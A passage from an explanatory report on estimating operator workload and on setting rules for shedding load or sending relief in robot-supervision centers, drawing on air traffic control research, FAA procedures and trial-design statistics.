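The one-minute forecast is moderately better than assuming nothing will change. The four-minute forecast improves suddenly, from .33 to .62, when the program can use four minutes of history. Giolando and Adams attribute this to a repeating pattern in the data. The pattern may come from the experiment's timetable, in which the load changed every seven and a half minutes in one of three fixed orders. Real requests don't follow such a timetable, so the shorter forecasts are more relevant to a center.

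### Checking one estimate against another

Giolando and Adams had no direct measure of workload, so they compared their predictions with values from IMPRINT Pro, a program that assigns a workload to each task a person is supposed to be doing. These values are the same for someone who finds the work easy and someone who is struggling. A sensor-based estimate that matched them perfectly would give the center no information it couldn't work out from the list of tasks.

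Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025), in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, estimated how much of a person's workload came from speaking. Their program measured the loudness, pitch and speed of speech in five-second recordings, and how much of the time the person was talking. A neural network turned these measurements into a score from 0 to 4, which the researchers compared with IMPRINT Pro's values.

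For people not in the training data, the correlation was only .08. One reason is that IMPRINT Pro modeled people as answering each radio message at a set time, but some answered late or not at all. When the researchers kept only the moments when IMPRINT Pro and their own voice detector matched on whether the person should be speaking, the typical error fell from 330% of the average value to 25%.

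This filtering removes many moments when the task model was wrong, but it also removes any when the voice detector was wrong, so the second figure is too favorable. The researchers acknowledged that the filtering would inflate the correlations and did not report them for the filtered data. An estimate based on speech would also be of little use for remote assistants who work silently.

Other researchers train their models on self-ratings. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023), for example, describes a model that predicts workload from traffic, trained on ratings that controllers gave three times in each 25-minute simulation. The drawback is that if controllers underrate their workload when they lose track of the traffic, a model trained on their ratings will underrate it too. Such a model could save people from answering prompts,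 but its agreement with the ratings can't show that it is more accurate than the ratings are.

To avoid this circularity, a center should check any estimate against something that neither the worker nor the model supplies, such as late responses or decisions that someone had to correct.

### Eye tracking and people the model hasn't seen

Eye tracking is easier to use at a desk than an EEG cap because a camera below the screen can record the eye movements. Lemetti and colleagues recorded the eye and head movements of 18 licensed controllers in a Swedish simulator. Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload aloud from 1 to 10. They rarely gave a rating above 4, so the researchers counted any rating of 4 or more as high.

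The best model distinguished high workload from the rest with an F1 score of .870. An F1 score is 1 if a model makes no mistakes and falls with missed cases and false alarms. When models had to distinguish three levels of workload, the best score was .788.

These scores do not show how well the model would work for a new controller, because the same 18 people supplied both the training and test data. The model compared each three-minute period with the most similar ones in the training data. Many of those probably came from the same person, since people differ in pupil size and blinking. If that person often gave high ratings, the model could correctly predict another high rating from these personal traits alone, without detecting any change in workload. Lemetti and colleagues left testing on new controllers for future work.

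Rolon-Merette, Hardy Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Cross-Participant Cognitive Load Classification Using Eye Tracking and Deep Learning*, tested their models on new people. The models separated low from high load with performance above 75%, and the best reached 85%. But the 89 participants were doing a laboratory memory task, recalling whether an item matched one shown a few steps earlier. Controllers and robot supervisors also move their eyes to search the screen, which could make the signal harder to interpret.

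Body measurements pose practical problems in real workplaces. Pupils react to light, so the effect of a bright video feed could be mistaken for a change in workload. Royal NLR's *Objective fatigue measurements in five European ATSPs* (2025) describes eye tracking over controllers' entire shifts of six to eight hours. Limited resources and operating conditions restricted the sample to four controllers at each of the five air traffic service providers.

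### When the signals disagree

*Mental Workload as a Predictor of ATCO's Performance* (Muñoz-de-Escalona, Leva and Cañas, 2024) compared several signals in the same people. Two groups of psychology students controlled simulated aircraft for two hours. One group gave an ISA rating every five minutes and the other every two minutes. The researchers also measured pupil size and the number of conflicts per aircraft.

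Traffic peaked four times, but conflicts rose sharply only twice. ISA ratings and pupil size were highest around those two times, so the researchers concluded that these measures predict poor performance better than the number of aircraft does. Over the whole session, however, the number of aircraft had the strongest correlation with conflicts.

| Signal | Correlation with conflicts, first group | Correlation with conflicts, second group | Delay after conflicts peaked |
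|---|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | .70 | .58 | Not reported |
| ISA rating | .49 | .39 | 0 to 2 minutes |
| Pupil size | .49 | .18 | 4 to 6 minutes |

The delays are a more serious problem for the researchers' conclusion. A signal that peaks after the conflicts may show that someone needs help to recover, but it hasn't predicted the conflicts. The students' pupils responded surprisingly slowly, since in laboratory studies pupils react to a single event within about nine seconds. Perhaps the students were still working hard to separate the aircraft several minutes later. The delays are also uncertain because they come from only two peaks in each group.

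Since signals can disagree for good reasons, a center shouldn't average them. If a person's rating is 90 on a scale of 100 and her queue is 10, the average of 50 looks normal and hides the fact that she has asked for attention. It is better to show the signals separately and find out why they differ:

- **High rating, short queue.** The person may have one very difficult request, or may be tired. A supervisor should take the rating seriously and ask.
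- **Low rating, long queue.** The requests may be easy, or the person may have lost track of them. A supervisor should check the oldest and most urgent ones first.
- **High sensor estimate, low rating.** The person may be overloaded without noticing, but stress or movement could also explain it. A supervisor should look at the work before moving any of it.

For most centers, the best signals to start with are the number of waiting requests, the share of time spent busy and a help button, because these are cheap and don't interrupt anyone. Occasional self-ratings can then cover what the software doesn't count. Body sensors are worth adding only if a trial shows that they catch problems the other signals miss, in people whose data wasn't used to train the model.

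## Setting a rule for shedding load or sending relief

A center that wants to act on workload ratings needs a written rule for when to act, what to do and when to stop. Air traffic control already has rules for handling excess traffic, but they start from a forecast of the number of aircraft, and supervisors use their judgment for the rest.

### How control centers handle overload today

The FAA gives every sector a limit on the number of aircraft, and software alerts a center's traffic managers when it predicts that a sector will reach its limit. The FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter* requires the managers to look at least an hour ahead, and preferably one and a half to two and a half hours. For a red alert, they tell the people who run the sector what to expect and recommend an action. For a yellow alert, they do this only if they think abnormal conditions will make the sector less efficient.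 They can also change a limit, for example during thunderstorms or when navigation equipment fails.

An older edition of the rule, in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), based the limits on how long aircraft took to cross the sector. The limit was five aircraft for a three-minute crossing and 15 for a nine-minute crossing, or about one new aircraft every 36 seconds, up to a standard maximum of 18. This formula counted an aircraft flying straight and level the same as one climbing through crossing traffic. The FAA later replaced it with a workload-based method developed with the MITRE Corporation, according to the FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*. The new method still relies on a model and doesn't collect ratings from controllers during a shift.

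If a sector gets too busy, the supervisor can divide it in two or bring in a second controller to share the tasks. Controllers can ask for this help, and they can refuse a handoff, as Stein's volunteers could. They can also drop some of their work. *General Control*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for controllers, requires them to provide certain additional services only when the work situation permits, and lists workload among the reasons for not providing them. A robot center could write a similar list of tasks that people may skip when they are busy, so that nobody has to choose what to skip under pressure.

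*En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) examined errors that happened after one controller had taken over work from another. When the takeover was meant to help a busy controller, the trouble typically began with a delay. Either the controller asked for help late, the supervisor was slow to respond, or the supervisor was slow to step in when the controller hadn't asked. The FAA's records described few such cases in detail, so they can't show which delay is most common. A rule based on ratings could help with all three, because it would prompt the supervisor without waiting for a request.

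No control center appears to use routine workload ratings to decide when to move work or send relief. According to *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, ISA has not had field trials in air traffic control. Working controllers have given other ratings in research studies. In *Real-Time Assessment of Operator State in Air Traffic Controllers Using Ocular Metrics*, eight controllers rated their workload and fatigue during live operations, and Balta and colleagues (2023) asked controllers about the demands of real control sessions.

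The largest example from live control rooms comes from oil and gas pipelines. An article in Pipeline & Gas Journal (2019) describes 254 workload assessments between 2011 and 2019, with more than 750 controllers from 77 control rooms. The controllers rated their alertness every hour of a 12-hour shift. This shows that people will give ratings at work, but the ratings were collected to assess the control rooms. Hourly ratings would be too slow for a rule that has to send help within minutes.

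### Which rating should start an action

If the rule waits for a rating of 5, help will come late, because on the scale suggested earlier for robot supervisors, a person who presses 5 has already lost track of some requests. Acting on a 4 gives an earlier warning but will produce more alerts. The Washington tower controller who felt "a little overwhelmed" would probably have pressed 4.

A center can use ratings of both 4 and 5 as triggers if it responds to them differently. The supervisor could look at a person's work immediately after one 5, but only after three consecutive ratings of 4. A single 4 should be enough for someone who almost never goes above 3, but the center shouldn't raise the threshold for someone who often presses 5.

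### One top rating or two in a row

Suppose 12 people supervise robots for eight hours and rate their workload every two minutes. They give 2,880 ratings (12 × 30 × 8). If 2% of these are top ratings, a rule that responds to every top rating will produce about 58 alerts. If half of the top ratings come straight after another top rating from the same person, a rule that requires two in a row will produce about 29.

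| | One top rating | Two top ratings in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per shift | 58 | 29 |
| Average time between alerts | 8 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average delay after an overload begins | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Longest delay | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Share of three-minute overloads caught | 100% | 50% |

The delays are calculated as if overloads start at random moments and an overloaded person answers every prompt at once with a 5, the top rating. Busy people answer late or not at all, so actual delays will be longer. A missed prompt just after a top rating should therefore count as a second top rating.

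If half of the top ratings follow another one, the 58 alerts would come from 29 separate spells of top ratings. If each spell has an even chance of continuing at the next prompt, about 14 of them would last for two or more ratings. The two-in-a-row rule would thus ignore the other 15 or so spells per shift, which have only one top rating each. Some would be slips of the finger, and others would be real overloads that ended quickly.

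People rarely enter a top rating by mistake twice in a row. If top ratings fell at random, only 2% of them would follow another, which is about one per shift instead of 29. Requiring a second consecutive top rating would therefore remove nearly all accidental alerts, but it would delay real ones by two minutes.

The FAA's traffic alerts involve the same choice. The software raises an alert for any 15-minute interval in which it predicts too much traffic, according to *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014). For a sector, one minute over the limit was enough to trigger an alert. *New Ways of Looking at Sector Demand and Sector Alerts* (2011) argued that a single minute doesn't adequately reflect controllers' workload for the whole interval. In 2014, the FAA also advised traffic managers to act mainly when a sector would stay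 at or above its limit for a sustained period, usually more than five minutes.

However, a traffic manager can see an hour in advance how long the excess should last, so being selective doesn't delay the response. A supervisor has to wait to find out whether a high rating will last.

### How quickly a robot needs help

Whether a four-minute delay is acceptable depends on what the robots are doing. A car stopped in a parking lot can usually wait that long, but a car on a railroad crossing can't, and a truck traveling at 65 miles per hour covers more than four miles in that time. The single-rating rule can take two minutes, which is also too slow for the car on the crossing and the truck.

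Ratings therefore can't protect a robot that needs an answer within seconds. The software has to send such requests to someone who is free, and the robot has to be able to reach a safe state if nobody answers. Ratings are better suited to slower problems, such as a person who has been falling further behind for ten minutes. A center could check which types of request its rule is fast enough for by comparing the longest safe wait for each type with the rule's longest delay plus the time help takes to arrive.

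Repeating the prompt one minute after a top rating, instead of two, would also cut the longest delay from four minutes to three, but it would interrupt the busiest people an extra time. A better compromise is for the supervisor to make a quick check after the first top rating and wait for the second before changing anyone's work. The person doesn't have to do anything for the check, and the supervisor can act immediately if something urgent is waiting.

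### When the help should end

If help ended as soon as the rating fell below 5, someone who pressed 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 4 would lose and regain work twice in 12 minutes. Each change takes attention from that person and from the colleague who takes the work. Help should therefore end at a lower rating than the one that starts it. SAHRTA, the system that automated tasks during overload, had a similar gap between its starting and ending levels.

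A reasonable starting point is to end the help after three ratings in a row of 3 or lower, which takes about six minutes. This also allows for ratings that stay high for a while after a rush. But a person may press 3 only because she is getting help, and she might soon press 5 again if all her work came back at once. The supervisor should therefore return the work in steps, for example by sending her new requests first and giving back her robots a few minutes later.

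### A ladder of actions

The first response should take little effort and be easy to reverse, because many alerts will turn out to be unnecessary. The steps below go from the smallest change to the largest. The numbers are only suggestions for a trial.

| Step | When | What the supervisor does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One 5, or three 4s in a row | Checks the person's oldest and most urgent requests | A minute of the supervisor's time |
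| 2 | Two 5s in a row | Holds new requests that can wait, and sends the rest to colleagues | Longer waits and more work for colleagues |
| 3 | Two more 5s after step 2 | Moves requests the person hasn't opened, then some robots | A short briefing |
| 4 | Several people at 5, or no colleague with time to spare | Reduces the number of robots at work | Slower service |
| 5 | Ratings stay high after the queue has cleared | Sends relief at the next quiet moment | A full handover |

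People should be able to ask for any step at any time. The supervisor should also be free to skip steps, since someone who feels ill needs relief at once.

Step 2 works only while colleagues have time to spare. Suppose all 12 people are busy 60% of the time. If the other 11 take over one person's new requests, they will be busy 65% of the time, and by the queue formula used earlier for radio calls, the average wait for a request will rise by about a quarter. If everyone is busy 85% of the time, the same change raises that figure to 93% and more than doubles the wait. The center then needs step 4, which is similar to restricting the flow of aircraft into a sector. It could delay new trips or keep robots out of areas where they often need help.

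For step 3, the center has to decide which robots to move. NASA's Langley Research Center plans to hand off an "unhealthy" drone so that one person can concentrate on it, according to Aptima's account of the July 2025 drone meeting. This makes sense if the drone needs attention for a long time. But the person already handling a problem usually understands it best, so it may be quicker to leave the difficult robot with them and move the quiet ones, which need little explanation.

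Everyone also has to know who is responsible for what. At the same meeting, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol described operations in which adding a second operator caused confusion because the operators' roles were less clearly defined. Help makes things worse if two people each think the other is answering a request. The software should show the name of the one person responsible beside each robot and each request.

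When alerts occur in the same sector at the same time every day and often need action, the FAA requires further analysis, which may lead to a change in the sector's design. A robot center could likewise analyze a street that causes a burst of requests every afternoon. Fixing the map or the route would be better than moving the requests to someone else each day.

### Why relief adds work at first

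Sending relief does not change the taskload, and the new person has to learn the situation before handling it. Bailey and colleagues describe an idealized handover in which the incoming controller studies the traffic, listens to a briefing, works out the outgoing controller's plan and imagines how the traffic will develop under that plan. If the incoming controller finds a conflict that the briefing left out, the two controllers have to decide whether to resolve it before or after the handover.

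Suppose a robot supervisor gets one request a minute and spends 50 seconds on each, leaving her 10 seconds to spare each minute. If a three-minute briefing for her replacement stops all work on requests, three build up, which is 150 seconds of work. The replacement, working at the same speed, needs 15 minutes to clear them (150 / 10). If the rush would have ended after ten minutes anyway, relief has prolonged it. Sending her new requests to a colleague for three minutes would have required no briefing and given her 150 seconds to catch up.

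A handover can go wrong even after a good briefing. Bailey and colleagues found 37 errors with some detail about what had gone wrong with the briefing, and just over half happened within ten minutes of the handover. Among those early errors, failing to use information from the briefing was almost twice as common as receiving an incomplete briefing. The person taking over therefore needs time to think as well as a checklist.

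Routine handovers seem fairly safe. *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, 2012) compared 290 errors at six US centers with about 1.4 million periods of work. The first ten minutes after a controller took over had the most errors, but also the most controllers working, because some periods were very short. The risk was 3.7 errors per 100,000 controllers who started the first ten minutes, and 3.4 per 100,000 who were still working in the next ten.

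Bailey suggested that 14 of the 52 errors in the first ten minutes might be related to handovers. That figure depends on rounding the two rates to 4 and 3 per 100,000, and it falls to four or five with the unrounded rates. But most handovers are done to give a controller a break, usually when traffic is light enough to do it safely, so the low average risk doesn't show that a handover during an overload is safe.

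Relief is better for tiredness, which doesn't go away when the queue gets shorter. If a tired supervisor takes 65 seconds for each request instead of 50, she can no longer keep up with one a minute, but a rested colleague can. The time saved over the next hour or two then makes up for a three-minute briefing at a quiet time. The UK CAA's *Policy on Fatigue and Air Traffic Controllers' Rostering System(s)* (2021) lists workload, sleep loss, long periods awake and the time of day as causes of fatigue. Taking away requests can help only with workload.

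Supervisors already base relief mainly on how long someone has been working. In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller describes a supervisor who looks up who has been working longest and sends the next person to relieve them. Bailey's data give only weak support for a particular time limit. Controllers made 41 errors between 60 and 80 minutes after taking over, compared with about 32 expected at the average rate, and chance could easily explain the difference. A center should keep its regular breaks and use ratings only to bring a break forward, for example when someone still presses 4 with no requests waiting.

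When relief is necessary, the outgoing and incoming people should overlap. SKYbrary's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*, a guide on an aviation safety website, advises the incoming controller to accept responsibility only when completely aware of the situation, and advises against replacing both members of a two-person team at once. In a robot center, the outgoing supervisor could finish the open requests while the incoming one takes the new ones. This avoids the three-minute stop in the example.

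### Whether people will answer honestly

A rating becomes harder to trust once it has consequences. People may press a higher button to get a rest or to support a case for more staff. They may press a lower one because they fear blame, worry that the company will think they can't do the job, or don't want to burden colleagues. Both can happen in the same room, so the average rating may look normal even when many individual ratings are misleading.

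Blame can make people less honest in error reports. After an operational error, the FAA's investigation also had to determine what should happen before a controller at fault could return to duty. Bailey and colleagues thought this made controllers unlikely to be open about what they had done. The researchers also heard that managers saw little benefit in the error database and had little reason to enter data carefully. Workload ratings could suffer in the same way if nothing ever happens when people press 5.

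The FAA's voluntary reporting program for controllers is designed to remove the fear of punishment. A committee with one member each from management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight service reviews every report. According to *Report on FAA's Air Traffic Safety Action Program* (2012), the FAA can't discipline an employee for a report the committee has accepted, although the committee can recommend training. A center could likewise promise in writing never to use workload ratings for discipline, pay or performance reviews. People would then have less reason to press a button that is too low, but just as much reason to press one that is too high.

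Pressure can also come from the consequences for the service. CHIRP, a confidential reporting program in the UK, describes regional airports that temporarily close their air traffic control because the controller has to take a break and nobody else is available. Controllers can exceed their duty times, but each case requires a formal report. CHIRP suggested letting controllers choose to make minor extensions without a formal report, but accepted that senior managers on site might pressure them. A robot supervisor could face similar pressure to press 4 if pressing 5 would halt deliveries across a city.

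The design of the rule can reduce these incentives:

- **Keep breaks separate from ratings.** If everyone gets regular breaks, people have less reason to press 5 to earn one.
- **Start with help that isn't a reward.** Five minutes without new requests is useful to someone who is overloaded and worth little to anyone else.
- **Base staffing mainly on counts.** The FAA "staffs to traffic", and a robot center can use the number and length of requests. One person who pressed 5 for an hour would add 30 top ratings, about half of what the whole room gives in the earlier example.
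- **Don't ask people to justify a rating.** The supervisor can ask what would help, which is more useful and less threatening.

The center should also check whether the ratings change when the rule begins. If people press 5 less often, the help may be working, or they may have become reluctant to press 5. To tell these apart, the center can compare ratings from similar situations before and after the rule began. Suppose that when four requests were waiting, people pressed 5 in 30% of cases before the rule and in 10% afterwards. Help should make such queues less common, but it gives people little reason to rate the same queue lower, so a drop this large would suggest that they have become reluctant to press 5.

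### Who sees the ratings

The shift supervisor needs to see current ratings by name, because an anonymous 5 doesn't show who needs help. Each person should be able to see their own record. Senior managers need only totals for planning, and these should cover enough people that nobody can work out an individual's ratings. If only two people work a night shift, each could calculate the other's rating from the average.

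*Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* states that the method has no particular ethical limits, because it can't work without the controllers' active cooperation. This argument is reasonable for volunteers in a simulator but less convincing when an employer requires people to answer, since they may cooperate only to keep their jobs.

The center also has to decide how long to keep the data. The FAA requires facilities to keep their logs of red alerts for 45 days, up from 15 in 2014. Those logs describe sectors, while workload ratings show how individuals were coping, which is a reason to delete the named records at least as quickly. Researchers can keep a copy with code numbers instead of names.

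Very strict rules on releasing records can also prevent useful research. For years, researchers knew how long controllers had been working when errors happened but not how long they worked when nothing went wrong. Agreements between the FAA and its employees prevented the release of those records even for research, according to Bailey. Researchers therefore couldn't test whether the early peak in errors was due to poor handovers. A center should agree with its staff on research uses before it collects any ratings. It should also find out whether investigators or a court could demand the ratings after an accident, so that it doesn't promise more privacy than it can provide.

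### Testing the rule before relying on it

In the first stage of a trial, the software should log the rule's alerts without acting on them. People give ratings, but supervisors don't see the alerts and continue to help people as they normally would. The help button, or any other way of asking for help, has to keep working, and everyone must know that a rating of 5 alone won't bring help. Otherwise, an overloaded person might wait for help that isn't coming.

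Before the trial starts, the center has to define overload without using the ratings. It could treat any period in which an urgent request waits longer than its safe limit as an overload. It could also ask experienced supervisors to judge recordings without seeing the ratings. It can then count how many overloads triggered an alert early enough to help, how many were missed and how many alerts came without an overload. It should also note how often the supervisor had already stepped in, since an alert adds little in those cases.

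The FAA's alert log is a useful model for a robot center's records. It includes the time of each alert, the expected impact, the recommended action and how the sector was staffed. Afterwards, the facility has to assess the effects of "action taken or not taken". A robot center could also record the operator's last few workload ratings and the number of waiting requests.

The center will probably try several thresholds and keep the one that works best. Some of that threshold's success will be luck, so the center should choose it using the first half of the data and test it on the second half.

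A rule that caught 30 of 30 overloads could still miss about 10% in the long run. With a 10% miss rate, it would have a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰). The table shows the highest miss rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Overloads, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures assume the overloads are independent. Thirty overloads from two people on one stormy evening would provide much less evidence than 30 from different people on different days.

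The logged stage also can't show how honestly people will rate their workload once a 5 brings help, or whether the help works. Testing this requires a controlled comparison. The center should randomly assign whole shifts rather than individuals, because helping one person changes the work of everyone else in the room. Each shift could have no prompts, prompts that the software only logs, or prompts that the supervisor acts on. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the interruptions, and comparing the last two shows the effect of acting on the ratings. A fourth group of shifts could get help based only on the queue and a help button.

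Late responses and corrected decisions are better main outcomes than the ratings, since people may give lower ratings just because they know that help is available. If, for example, 5% of responses are normally late and the center hopes to reduce this to 4%, a standard calculation shows that it would need about 6,700 requests for each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twelve people who each handle 20 requests an hour would reach that number in four shifts.

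Four shifts would be too few, because one storm or new software release could affect a whole shift and be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Running dozens of shifts, with each procedure spread evenly across weekdays and times of day, would be safer. The center should also count late responses for the whole room, including those of colleagues who took on extra requests. If the increase in late responses among these colleagues matches the decrease among the people they helped, the rule has only shifted the delays from one group to the other, and the center needs more people or fewer robots.
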